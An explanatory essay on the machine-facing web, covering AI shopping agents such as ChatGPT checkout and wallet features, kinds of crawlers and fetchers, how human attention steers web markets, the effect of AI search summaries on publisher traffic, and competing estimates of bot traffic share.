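# The machine-facing web and the decoupling of economic activity from human attention

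## What is the machine-facing web, and what would decoupling from human attention mean?

The machine-facing web is the part of the web that people build for software, or that software uses more than people do. People originally wrote web pages for other people to read, and the web's markets developed around human attention, meaning the looking, reading, clicking and choosing that take people's time and leave a trace. Publishers, platforms and sellers use that trace, the attention signal, to decide what to offer next. Software now does a growing share of the looking, choosing and writing. Some researchers see this as an early case of decoupling, in which activity grows or changes direction without responding to what people attend to or want.

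OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025), which announced the Instant Checkout feature, gives the example of a runner who asks ChatGPT for the best running shoes under $100. ChatGPT finds products from across the web, compares them and shows the runner a ranked list. She taps a button to buy one pair and confirms the order, the address and the payment details. ChatGPT then sends the order to the shop's computers in a shared format, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI developed with the payments company Stripe. If the shop accepts the order, it takes the payment and sends the shoes, and the runner never has to open its website.

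Instant Checkout's weak results had pushed both OpenAI and the retailers towards other solutions by March 2026, according to Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026). In November OpenAI tried again with ChatGPT Wallet, which hands more of the purchase to software. It lets AI agents pay without access to the user's card details, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). (An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, with little or no human input between them.) The user still reviews the items, sees the total, selects a card and approves the purchase with a check such as a fingerprint scan, as Steele (2026) explains in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*.

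OpenAI expects that step to shrink. *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that the company eventually wants users to delegate purchases within limits on spending, category or time period. The runner could then ask for a new pair every spring and never see a list. Few shoppers are near that point. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that far more American adults have used AI for some shopping task than trust it to handle the transaction.

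### The kinds of automated visitor

Several programs may have visited the shoe shop's website before that sale. Months earlier, a training crawler may have copied its pages. Crawlers are programs that fetch web pages in bulk, and training crawlers collect material for building AI models. OpenAI's is called GPTBot, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has ClaudeBot. A search crawler fetches the same pages so that an assistant can find them later. OpenAI uses a separate crawler for search, OAI-SearchBot, and tells site owners that they can therefore appear in ChatGPT's search results while refusing to let their text be used for training.

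When the runner types her question, another kind of program, called a fetcher, may immediately open a particular page to help answer it. ChatGPT-User and Claude-User are fetchers. Cloudflare carries and protects traffic for millions of websites, and its *Bot reference* sorts the robots of several AI companies along the same lines, into "AI Crawler", "AI Search" and "AI Assistant".

All of these programs only retrieve pages. An agent also clicks, fills in forms and, where the site allows it, buys things. Google has a separate name, Google-Agent, for agents that run on its own machines and, by its description, navigate the web and perform actions at a user's request. PPC Land, a marketing news site, dates the name's addition to Google's public list to 20 March 2026. Many agents are hard to recognise because they work through ordinary browsers and do what people usually do there. *FP-Agent*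 (2026), a study of how to detect them, found that the browser's technical fingerprint helps little when several agents share it, but that typing, scrolling and mouse movements did distinguish the agents from people and from one another.

In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) list hostile bots that copy a competitor's prices, harvest data or send nuisance messages. They complain that websites often treat a user's own agent as one more malicious bot. The two can look alike from the server's side, and the categories also overlap. An agent choosing a restaurant for someone may scrape reviews from many pages, or hand the scraping to a second program.

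Site owners state their wishes about automated visits in a file called robots.txt. AI companies disagree about whether the file applies to visits requested by a user. Anthropic applies it to all three of its robots, including Claude-User. OpenAI warns that the rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User because a user initiates the action, and Google's user-triggered fetchers generally ignore the file for the same reason. This small technical difference depends on whether a visit is treated as the machine's or as that of the person who requested it.

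According to Cloudflare data reported by Fortune (2026), bots made 57.5% of webpage requests in June 2026. This gives an idea of how much web traffic is automated, but not of how much of that automated traffic serves a person's purpose, because the total includes both requests from price scrapers and requests made for a waiting runner.

### Reader, author and buyer

People have been the web's readers, writers and buyers. *Agentic Web* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes an older web where users moved between pages themselves and decided what to do at every step. To book a flight, a person visited travel sites, adjusted filters, compared tickets across several tabs and made the booking. In what the paper calls the Agentic Web, the same person gives one instruction (a flight to New York next weekend, within budget) and an agent does the rest. People remain the "end users", while agents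 become the "mid users" that navigate, process and generate content.

Machines take over every role in that picture, but they can also take over each one separately. For decades, search engines have used software to read pages that people wrote, while people still did the buying. A shop can have a language model write its product descriptions and sell only to people who read them and fill in the order form themselves, so that only the writing is automated. Or the runner can read reviews by other runners, choose a pair, and tell an agent to order it when the price falls below $100, so that software handles only the purchase. Yang and colleagues also foresee agents generating content as it is needed and other agents consuming it.

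People and software can also share a single role. Buying includes picking a product, authorising the payment and carrying it out. With Instant Checkout, software narrowed the options, and the runner picked the product and authorised the payment. With ChatGPT Wallet, software can also carry out the payment, but she must still approve each purchase. Under a standing spending limit, she would authorise purchases once, in advance, without having seen the goods. Reading and writing can be shared too. An assistant may go through ten reviews and give the runner a paragraph to read, and an editor may still decide whether a machine's draft is published. A claim that machines "do the buying" is therefore hard to assess without knowing which part of buying they do.

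### Principals and agents

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The runner is the principal of her shopping agent. Simpler programs have principals too. A retailer is the principal of the bot it uses to copy a rival's prices, and OpenAI is the principal of GPTBot. Hostile bots therefore tend to serve somebody's goals. They are a nuisance or worse to the site's owner, whose interests conflict with those goals, but they are not a sign of decoupling.

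Pattison and colleagues draw on an old account of delegated authority, which they trace to Hobbes and Locke. On this account, a delegate needs no entitlement of its own, because the principal is exercising their own entitlement through it. If the runner may look at a shop's prices, her agent may look at them for her. Platforms often disagree. Pattison and colleagues see a stricter standard forming in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI search company. Under that standard, an agent would need the platform's permission as well as its user's.

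Even when an agent acts for a principal, things other than the principal's wishes can influence the result. ChatGPT's ranking of merchants selling the same product took into account price, availability, quality and whether the merchant had enabled Instant Checkout. OpenAI said it did this for the sake of the user's experience and that merchants' fees did not influence product results, which may well be true. But the runner asked for good shoes under $100, and the list she saw depended partly on a criterion she had not mentioned and probably did not know about.

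### Three situations, and a definition of decoupling

A useful test is whether the activity would change if people's wants changed. If runners came to prefer wider shoes, for example, the answer would depend on who or what chooses the shoes.

In *assisted choice*, machines do the work and a person chooses. An example is the runner who picks one pair of shoes from a ranked list, however many programs put the list together. If she prefers wide shoes, she picks a wide pair, the shop sells one, and the manufacturer has some reason to make more. The list does influence her choice by limiting her options, but shop windows and search results have long done that too.

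In *delegated choice*, machines choose in pursuit of a person's goal. The runner asks her agent for shoes under $100, and it buys a pair. Many pairs meet that limit, so the agent's choice among them depends on something else, perhaps habits from its training, the order of the search results, or the wording of a product page. The purchase depends on her price preference because she stated it. If she did not mention width, and the agent neither asked nor knew, a change in her taste for wide shoes would not change which pair it buys.

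This middle case is disputed. One reason to count it as human steering is that a person who delegates a purchase may still get what she wants while giving it almost no attention. Attention has also always been an imperfect record of what people want. Pattison and colleagues point out that much of the web is designed to capture and steer attention for profit, and they argue that a well-aligned agent could work towards goals that its user endorses on reflection. On this view, an agent could bring the web closer to what people want even as they look at it less.

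The doubt is about what the instruction leaves out and whether anyone corrects the errors. If shoes pinch, the buyer returns them and the seller learns something from the return. If an agent renews a phone contract on slightly worse terms and nobody reads it, nobody complains. Delegated choice can be closely tied to human wants in one market and loosely tied in another, even when the same agent acts in both, so it makes little sense to class all of it as coupled or decoupled.

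*Full decoupling* is the situation in which no person's goals explain the activity, meaning that nobody's goals account for its current amount and direction. Some person or company started every program now running on the web, so a human origin proves very little. A person's goals can still explain activity that no human reads. Probably nobody looks at the message in which ChatGPT passes an order to a shop, but the message was sent only because a runner wanted shoes.

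A small and rather comic example predates AI agents. In *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), a blog post preserved by the AI Incident Database, the biologist Michael Eisen describes watching two booksellers' prices for new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology. Once a day, one seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper. Some hours later, the other seller's program set its price at 1.270589 times the new figure. Eisen guessed that this second seller had no copy and planned to buy the first seller's if an order came in, so it needed a margin. Each rule was sensible alone, but together they raised both prices by about 27% a day (0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268), or more than tenfold in ten days. The more expensive copy reached $23.7 million before somebody noticed and the cheaper one dropped to $106.23.

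Both sellers ran their programs to make money from a book, but that does not explain a price of $23.7 million, which suited neither of them and which no reader would have paid. If every biologist in the world had lost interest in the book that week, the two programs would have gone on producing the same numbers. So the price was fully decoupled from human attention, though only for one book and a few weeks, and it came back down once a person looked. The case also shows that each program can remain its owner's tool even when their interaction produces an outcome that serves nobody.

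Researchers on AI risk worry about what might happen if the same thing occurred on a large scale and nobody could correct it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states have served people partly because they needed human work and choices to run, and that they may stop serving people as AI replaces both. The web is one place where that replacement can be observed early. Pattison and colleagues start from the opposing view that a properly authorised agent remains an instrument of its principal, and they expect such agents to give ordinary users more power over platforms. They grant, however, that reliably aligning agents with users' interests is still a central technical and institutional challenge.

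## How does human attention steer what the web offers?

The web holds far more pages than anyone could read, so much depends on which ones people choose to look at. Herbert Simon wrote in a 1971 essay that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", because information uses up the attention of the people who receive it. The blog Conversable Economist (2015) reprints the essay's main passages.

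Simon thought that most of the cost of information falls on the reader. He suggested that his friends work out what the *New York Times* cost them, including the time they spent reading it. He also argued that a new computer or department saves people attention only if it takes in more information than it puts out. A search engine meets this condition when it goes through billions of pages and returns ten links. An AI assistant that reads those ten pages and returns one paragraph meets it more easily.

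Scarcity also makes attention informative. A runner who spends her evening reading about wide shoes has passed over everything else she could have read, and a publisher can learn something about what she wants from that choice.

### The feedback loop

The loop starts with the traces that people leave when they visit, click, link and buy, which software turns into rankings. Google's original ranking formula, PageRank, counts a link as a recommendation by the person who made it, and gives the link more weight if many other pages link to the page it comes from. Recommender systems, which choose what to show each user, rely more on behaviour. They have to be very selective because users of Twitter (now X), for example, write about 400 million posts a day and each reads only a few hundred, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*. In April 2023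 Twitter's software ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of response, such as replying to a post or spending at least two minutes on it.

In advertising auctions, people's attention, measured in clicks, helps decide which advertisement appears and what it costs. In a common design, advertisers bid for each click, and the platform multiplies each bid by the chance that somebody will click. Suppose one shoe shop bids $1.00 for an advertisement that 2% of people would click, and another bids $0.80 for one that 4% would click. The first is worth 2 cents to the platform each time it appears and the second is worth 3.2 cents, so the lower bidder wins. It pays only what it needs to beat its rival, which is $0.50 a click.

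Platforms also watch how people behave to decide how many advertisements to show. *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (2026) describes an experiment on a platform where people search for apps. For 66 days, the platform showed randomly chosen groups of users between one and six advertisements per search. The five million users in the experiment installed about 377,000 apps from advertisements and 15.5 million from the ordinary results, so advertisements accounted for about 2.4% of installs.

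Publishers and sellers produce more of whatever attracted visitors. *The Web economy* (2011), a review of research on web markets, describes attention as the web's "currency" because it gives both amateurs and professionals a reason to keep adding to the web.

A small example with invented numbers shows how this works for a publisher. A website has a guide to wide running shoes that gets 50,000 visits a month. The page carries four advertisements, and advertisers pay $5 per thousand views:

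50,000 visits × 4 advertisements = 200,000 views

200,000 ÷ 1,000 × $5 = $1,000 a month

The same site has a guide to shoelaces that gets 2,000 visits and earns $40. If each guide costs $700 a month to keep up to date, the owner will keep the first guide, drop the one on shoelaces and perhaps start one on wide hiking boots. The owner can make these choices without readers saying what they want. If runners' tastes changed, their visits would move to other pages, and the owner would have a reason to change the site's guides to match.

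### Does attention cause production?

It is harder to show that attention causes this effect, because readers and writers may be reacting to the same news. Ciampaglia, Flammini and Menczer (2015), in *The production of information in the attention economy*, approached this problem by studying timing on Wikipedia. Because Wikipedia carries no advertisements, advertising revenue can't explain any response to attention there.

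They took 93,491 articles that people created in 2012 and measured the traffic to each one's neighbours, the articles that link to it or that it links to. They calculated (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b*), where *b* is the neighbours' median traffic in the week before the new article appeared and *a* is the median in the week after. A negative value means that people were already reading about the topic before somebody wrote the article. For comparison, they calculated the same measure for a similar number of older articles around random dates.

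Attention came first more often than the comparison would predict. The difference was small for typical articles, since both sets of values cluster tightly around zero, but very large at the extremes. A value of −0.5, which means three times as much traffic before as after, was more than a hundred times more likely around a new article than around an old one. For instance, somebody wrote a page on the *Titanic* survivor Rhoda Abbott after the hundredth anniversary of the sinking. The order sometimes reversed after unexpected events. Articles on the killing of the US ambassador in Libya appeared almost at once, and most readers came afterwards.

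Writers who respond quickly to attention also get more of it. In a sample of 20,000 of the new articles, those that appeared within about three days of a peak in traffic to their neighbours attracted far more readers than earlier or later ones. The best time was two or three days after the peak.

Ciampaglia and colleagues say that their results fit a model in which demand leads to supply, but they leave open whether demand is the cause. Social media conversations could both send people to old pages and prompt someone to write a new one. Writers probably also looked at related pages while they worked, which would inflate traffic before the new page appeared, although there are too few writers to explain the bursts on popular topics. So the study gives good evidence that new articles tend to follow attention, but weaker evidence that attention is why people write them.

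### What clicks fail to show

The loop can work perfectly and still give people things they do not want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to the host of a party where a guest has eaten nearly all the crisps. The host might reasonably refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping somebody will take it away.

Their model gives each user an impulsive self and a reflective self. The impulsive self moves on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it. The reflective self compares staying with doing something else, but it decides only when the impulsive self does not react. Each item is worth *v* on average to the reflective self until that self loses interest, and nothing afterward. The time spent on each item would be worth *W* elsewhere. After each item, the reflective self stays interested with probability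 *q*, and the impulsive self takes control with probability *p*.

On these assumptions, a user views 1/(1 − *q*) worthwhile items on average and then another *p*/(1 − *p*) on impulse. The net value of a visit is therefore (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*). The table shows results for *q* = 0.9, *v* = 1.5 and *W* = 1, which are again invented values.

| Chance that impulse takes control (*p*) | Average items per visit | Net value to the user |
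|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 19, if the user came | −4 |

If a platform made its content more tempting, visits would grow from 10 items to 14 while their value to the user fell from 5 to 1. Once *p* passed about 0.83, the reflective self would expect to lose by visiting, and the user would suddenly quit. Visits can also grow longer because they are more valuable. If *q* rose to 0.95 and impulse played no part, both the length and the value of a visit would double. The platform in this model wants its users to be better off, but it observes only how long they stay, so it cannot easily tell the two cases apart.

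In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues looked for this gap on Twitter. In February 2023 they collected the first ten posts that the ranking software would have shown each of 806 American users, along with the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about every post, including whether they wanted to see posts like it.

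People liked the software's selection slightly better overall, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how much answers typically vary), but they liked its political posts less than those in the chronological list, by 0.18. The selected posts also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the ranking made people spend more time on the site, so for political posts, the software was getting more attention with material that people said they wanted less. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the audit compared the two lists at only one point in time.

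A newer study suggests that much depends on which traces the software uses. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the basic values reported by 715 American X users, such as caring for others or keeping to tradition, with the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from accounts they followed matched their values moderately well (average correlation 0.30), but the posts that the ranking pushed up tended to go against their values (correlation −0.15).

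Replies may be part of the explanation. The posts people liked or reposted usually fitted their values, but people often replied to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of the responses that Epstein and colleagues recorded, but X can give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Arguing with a post may therefore lead X to show someone more posts they disagree with. The researchers have not yet tested this mechanism directly, and their data on personal responses come from just 149 people. In a repeat of the study, the ranking matched Republicans' values very slightly and still went against Democrats'.

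Some clicks show no interest because they are fraudulent. A website's owner can collect money by running a program that clicks on the site's own advertisements, or a company can click on a rival's advertisements to use up the rival's budget. In the shoe guide example, a program that loaded the page 50,000 times would earn the owner the same $1,000 as 50,000 runners, if nobody caught it. Sellers can also post fake ratings to make a recommender system favour their products. Advertising companies try to filter out false traffic, but successful fraud looks like human attention, so its extent is hard to measure.

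AI agents are therefore replacing an attention signal that already mixed considered choices with impulses, arguments and fake activity. Even an imperfect agent might serve people better than that signal did.

### When an assistant reads the page

When an assistant reads a page for someone, the publisher no longer gets that person's click. The best evidence comes from Google's AI Overviews, which place a written summary above the search results and became a standard part of Google in the United States in May 2024.

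Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) follows 900 American adults who let researchers record their browsing in March 2025. About 18% of their 68,879 Google searches produced a summary. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and in 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source inside the summary in only 1% of visits. They stopped browsing after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

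Summaries appear more often for long searches and for questions, so searches with summaries already differed from those without. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same data in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, controlling for the wording of each search and the habits of each person, and found that the gap remained. They make no claim about cause. They also had to repeat the searches in April to find out which ones produced a summary, so some people may have seen different results when they first searched.

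A later experiment found that Google's AI summaries caused its participants to click on fewer ordinary results. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 Americans who installed a browser extension for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed the summaries and moved the other results up, and participants generally did not recognise what it was doing. On searches that would normally produce a summary, participants made 0.61 clicks on ordinary results per search when the summary was removed and 0.38 when it was shown, a reduction of 38%. On searches that produced no summary, the two groups behaved alike. In a later article for ProMarket, the researchers put the reduction at 39.8%.

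People in the experiment did not search more when they saw summaries, so extra searches did not make up for the lost visits to websites. People who searched without summaries were no less satisfied. Clicks on advertisements in the search results did not change either, so Google kept that income while the websites whose pages supplied the answers lost visitors.

The effect of AI summaries on a whole website can be much smaller. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, compared about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with their German versions, because summaries were not yet a standard part of Google in Germany. After May 2024, average monthly visits from search engines fell from 4,222 to 3,559 per English article, or 15.7%. Visits to the German versions also fell, from 624 to 557, or 10.8%, so most of the English decline probably had other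 causes. The English articles lost 5.45% of their search traffic relative to the German versions, and 4.82% relative to the French ones.

These findings are compatible because the Wikipedia figure averages over many visits that the change did not affect. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, and in 2024 Google showed summaries for only some searches. Summaries have probably become more common since. They appeared in about 42% of searches in Agarwal and Sen's experiment in early 2026, compared with Pew's 18% a year earlier, although the experiment recruited especially active internet users. The experiment also sent a third group to Google's AI Mode, which replaces the usual list of results with a conversation. Those who stayed clicked through to publishers even less, but many dropped out or found ways around the restriction.

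A 5% loss of visits would reduce the shoe guide's monthly income from $1,000 to $950, still enough to cover its $700 cost. A 38% loss would leave 31,000 visits and $620, and the guide would lose $80 a month. The owner might then close it even though just as many runners wanted to know about wide shoes and the summaries that answered them drew on the guide. Falling visits, which used to suggest that readers had lost interest, may now mean only that they got the answer elsewhere.

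It is much less certain that people write less as a result. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan mention earlier research which found that the Wikipedia articles most similar to ChatGPT's output lost more readers than others after ChatGPT appeared. The evidence that people also edited them less was weaker. Reddit even seems to have gained, as its communities received more comments from more people after AI Overviews arrived, perhaps because the summaries cite Reddit so often. The loop can evidently survive when a summary sends people to its source.

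It can also survive when the publisher runs the assistant. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) reports on an experiment with 37,561 readers who searched the *Washington Post*'s own website in autumn 2024. Above the usual results, some readers saw an AI answer that cited up to five of the newspaper's articles. The study concludes that these answers made readers' collective attention more diverse and increased their shared consumption of information. The newspaper could still see what its readers asked and which articles they opened. When Google gives the answer, Google receives the question, and the publisher learns about it only if somebody clicks or Google passes the information on.

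Agents that choose for people would remove more of the loop, including the advertising that AI Overviews have left intact. Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues (*Who Are We Recommending To?*, 2026) point out that paid placement loses its effect when no person sees the list. They expect sellers to compete to be picked by software, in what Yang and colleagues call the "agent attention economy". A shop would still receive the runner's order and could learn from it which shoes sell. But the website whose guide led her agent to that pair would get no visit from her and no advertising income, and its publisher might not know that the guide had helped.

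## How much web traffic comes from machines, and on whose behalf?

Estimates of the machine share of web traffic run from about a third to about two thirds, mostly because companies count different kinds of request on different websites. The best-known figure is Cloudflare's 57.5% of webpage requests for June 2026. Matthew Prince, the company's chief executive, announced on X on 3 June that bots had passed people. He had expected this at the "end of 2027, then early 2027", according to the post quoted in IBM's *The web’s top user?*

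The share of traffic from programs seems to have grown since. SEOmator's *GEO Data Report, October 2026* (2026), which summarises Cloudflare's public data, attributes 35.0% of October's requests to people, leaving about 65% for programs. These appear to be requests for web pages, which Cloudflare's *AI Insights* page breaks down by type of visitor.

### Web pages or all requests

The 57.5% covers only requests for HTML, the file that holds a page's text and structure. A browser that opens a page also requests its images, scripts and other files, while a crawler often requests only the HTML. Suppose the guide to wide running shoes consists of one HTML file and 19 others, and 40 people and 60 crawlers each open it once. If the crawlers request only the HTML, they make 60% of the HTML requests but only 7% of all requests (60 of 860).

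Cloudflare also publishes a count of all requests, and people still make most of them. Bots made 35.49% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 30.13% a year earlier, according to TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026). Their share rose by 6.8 points in the year to September. At that pace, bots would make half of all requests in about two more years, later than even Prince's first forecast.

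The bot share of all requests is easily confused with the bot share of HTML requests. FlowingData's *bot traffic surpasses human traffic* (2026) compared the June majority with a bot share of 30% nine months earlier and raised the possibility of 90% the following year. But the 30% matches the count of all requests. Bots already made most HTML requests in 2025, when people made 43.5% of them, according to PPC Land's *bots now outnumber humans on the web* (2026). In the first week of June 2026, people made 42.6%, less than one point lower. *Cloudflare Radar Special Report* (Weiss, 2026) also put bots above half of HTML requests in the first quarter of 2026. So June was probably not the turning point that Prince's announcement suggested.

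Some of the growth since June may come from a change in how requests are classified. On 24 September the bot share of all requests jumped, from an average of 35.2% earlier in the month to 39.6% for the rest of it. The same jump appeared that day in the United States, Germany and Singapore. TechnologyChecker suspects that Cloudflare changed what it classifies as automated, which seems likely because human traffic rarely shifts overnight in three distant countries at once. The October figure of 65% comes after this jump.

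### Each company's own customers

No company sees the whole web, but Cloudflare says more than 20% of it sits behind its network, which makes its sample unusually broad. Thales, a French technology group that sells protection against bots, bases its *Bad Bot Report* (2026) on data from its own security teams. The report found that bots generated 53% of web traffic in 2025, up from 51% in 2024. It classed 40% of all traffic as "bad bots" and 13% as good ones. TechnologyChecker points out that firms like Thales see a lot of traffic to login pages, checkouts and other pages that hostile bots target.

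Bots overtook people earlier in Thales's data than in Cloudflare's. The yearly series in Thales's report shows an even split in 2023 and the first bot majority in 2024, although *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) dates the crossover to 2023. People's share in that series fell from 63% in 2019 to 50% in 2023, before AI agents were in common use, and then by only three more points by 2025. Akamai, another large network company, put bots at 42% of traffic in 2024 (TechSpot, *Bots have officially overtaken humans on the internet*, 2026), nine points below Thales's figure for the same year.

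The most dramatic growth rate comes from HUMAN Security, a company that defends websites against fraud. *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) analyses more than a quadrillion interactions on the websites of the company's customers in 2025. It found that traffic from AI agents grew by 7,851% in a year, or about eightyfold, though from a very low base. Even in December 2025, agents accounted for only 1.7% of AI-driven traffic, which is itself only part of automated traffic. Training crawlers accounted for 74%, and scrapers, which fetch current information for AI products, for 24%.

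The report's less startling figures, which may be more useful, show that automated traffic as a whole grew by 23.5% in 2025 and human traffic by 3.1%. The machine share rose on these websites because automated traffic grew faster than human traffic. Other websites have lost human visitors. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, by Cloudflare's Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, reports that human traffic has fallen by as much as 40% in less than a year in some of the most heavily crawled categories.

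### How detectors sort people from programs

Many bots give their names when they request a page, which makes them easy to count. Lee and Elmore's *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* describes how Cloudflare classifies the rest. Cloudflare labels a request "definitely automated" if it matches a known technical fingerprint, and "likely automated" if a machine-learning model gives it a high enough score. The total therefore includes many educated guesses.

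Bots that imitate people make counts of machine traffic too low. Thales found that 41% of bot attacks used the Chrome browser to pass as ordinary visitors. Lee and Elmore describe visits in which a person browses a shop, an agent handles the checkout, and the person then takes over again. Labelling such a visit as either human or machine would be partly wrong.

False alarms inflate the count of bots, because they label people's requests as automated. Osmonbekov cites a University of Bamberg study in which detection systems gave false alarms on 7% to 15% of real traffic. If Cloudflare's system wrongly labelled 15% of people's requests and missed no bots, a measured human share of 42.5% would mean a true share of 42.5 ÷ 0.85 = 50%. That is an extreme case, since every system misses some bots, but an error of this size could change whether people or programs appear to be the majority.

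Bots can also give false names. HUMAN Security found that a significant portion of the requests that claimed to be from ChatGPT, Mistral and Perplexity bots did not come from the companies that run those bots. In *Cloudflare*, a Search Engine Journal article, Manic (2026) reports that the largest "AI crawler" on his website was really a program that used a nonprofit's name while looking for login details.

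Figures for individual countries need even more care. Cloudflare classed more than 90% of requests from Gibraltar and more than three-quarters of those from Singapore as automated. TechSpot attributes this mainly to where companies keep their servers and to VPNs, services that route people's traffic through other countries.

### What the machines come for

Most automated page requests come from bots that Cloudflare does not class as AI. The table combines two sets of October figures from SEOmator, one on kinds of visitor and one on the purposes of AI crawling. We assume that the second set covers both AI bots and mixed-purpose crawlers, such as Googlebot, which collect pages for both search and AI products. This assumption fits the numbers closely.

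| Source of the request | Approximate share of page requests, October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Non-AI bots | 54.6% |
| People | 35.0% |
| AI training crawlers | 4.5% |
| Mixed-purpose crawlers | 4.0% |
| AI search crawlers | 1.2% |
| Fetches that a user triggered | 0.4% |
| AI bots with no declared purpose | 0.2% |

This breakdown casts doubt on Prince's explanation that bots passed people because "agentic traffic" was growing so fast. Between 2025 and October 2026, non-AI bots rose from 47.9% to 54.6% of page requests, and AI bots only from 4.2% to 6.3%. The non-AI group can include price scrapers, programs that check whether a website is working, and attacks. It may also include agents that Cloudflare has not recognised.

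Cloudflare may leave even agents it recognises out of its user-triggered category. In late September it began to attribute a bot named "ChatGPT agent" to OpenAI, and in October this bot made 65% of OpenAI's requests. OpenAI's training and search crawlers therefore made at most 35% of the company's requests, and these were 9.8% of all AI-bot requests. If these figures come from the same count, the agent's requests equalled at least 18% of the AI-bot total, and Cloudflare must have put most of them outside the user-triggered category, which makes up only 3.9%.

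The reported share of AI crawling for each purpose also depends partly on how crawlers are categorized. When Cloudflare revised its categories, training's share of AI crawling in August 2026 rose from 40.15% to 48.25% and search's fell from 16.45% to 8.35%, although the crawlers' behavior had not changed. PPC Land's article on the June crossover reports training as 50.6% of all traffic, but that figure seems to be its share of AI crawling alone.

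Still, search grew from 2.6% of AI-bot requests in January to 11.6% in October, while training stayed at about 44%. User-triggered fetches rose from 2.2% to 3.9%. They are far more common on the websites that HUMAN Security protects, where OpenAI's fetcher, ChatGPT-User, alone generated 31.8% of AI-driven traffic in 2025. Nearly all the AI traffic in that sample went to shopping, media and travel websites, which carry the current prices and news that people often ask assistants for.

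Attacks can fall into several of these categories, because Cloudflare's table sorts bots by type, not by harm. Thales's 40% is the broadest estimate of harmful bot traffic. HUMAN Security found that nearly one in five visits to a typical customer's website was a scraping attempt. It also warns that a shopper's agent and a fraudster's agent can behave alike up to the checkout.

Websites therefore often can't tell from the traffic alone whom a program serves. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes the same problem for honest agents, which act for millions of people but reach websites through intermediaries that hide the user. The shoe shop may know that a request came from an AI company but not whether a runner was waiting for the answer.

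### Pages fetched for each visitor sent back

The crawl-to-referral ratio measures how much human attention a website gets in return for letting a company's programs read it. Cloudflare divides the number of HTML pages that the programs fetch by the number of visits that arrive from the company's own products. A ratio of 100 means that the company fetched 100 pages for each visitor it sent. SEOmator gives these values for 2026:

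| Company | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Anthropic | 47,778 | 1,913 | 484 |
| OpenAI | 1,308 | 255 | 782 |
| Perplexity | 111 | 295 | 4,049 |
| Mistral | 22 | 29,943 | no visits counted |

Anthropic's ratio fell because Claude began sending people to the pages it cited. Perplexity's rose because its crawler made many more requests, without a matching increase in visits. The crawler's share of AI-bot requests grew from 0.18% in June to 2.57% in October.

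OpenAI's rise in October is mostly a measurement error. Cloudflare recognises visits from ChatGPT by the Referer header, in which the browser names the page the visitor came from. ChatGPT's links stopped passing on this header in October. SEOmator could still identify these visitors on its own website because ChatGPT adds a tag to its links. There, visits from ChatGPT rose 48% from September to October, while the proportion with the header fell from about half to almost none.

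PPC Land's *crawl to referral ratio* explains that the published ratios are upper limits, because visits from some phone and desktop apps also lack the header. It also mentions the objection that training crawlers were never meant to send visitors to websites. That is a fair defence of the crawlers, but it does not help a publisher who pays for a shoe guide with advertisements. The large and lasting gap between Google's ratio and those of the AI companies matters more to this publisher than any single ratio.

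### Why a majority of requests is weak evidence of decoupling

Agents can make most web requests even when people do most tasks themselves. Suppose people have 1,000 things to look up or buy. They give 100 of these tasks to agents, which fetch 50 pages for each. They do the other 900 themselves and open 5 pages for each. The agents fetch 5,000 pages in total, and the people open 4,500.

Agents: 100 × 50 = 5,000 pages

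People: 900 × 5 = 4,500 pages

Machine share: 5,000 ÷ 9,500 ≈ 53%

Machines now make most of the requests, but they request every page for a task that a person chose. The number 50 is hypothetical, but agents do tend to read more than people do. Sandi Besen of IBM Research said a research agent may run about 20 searches for one question.

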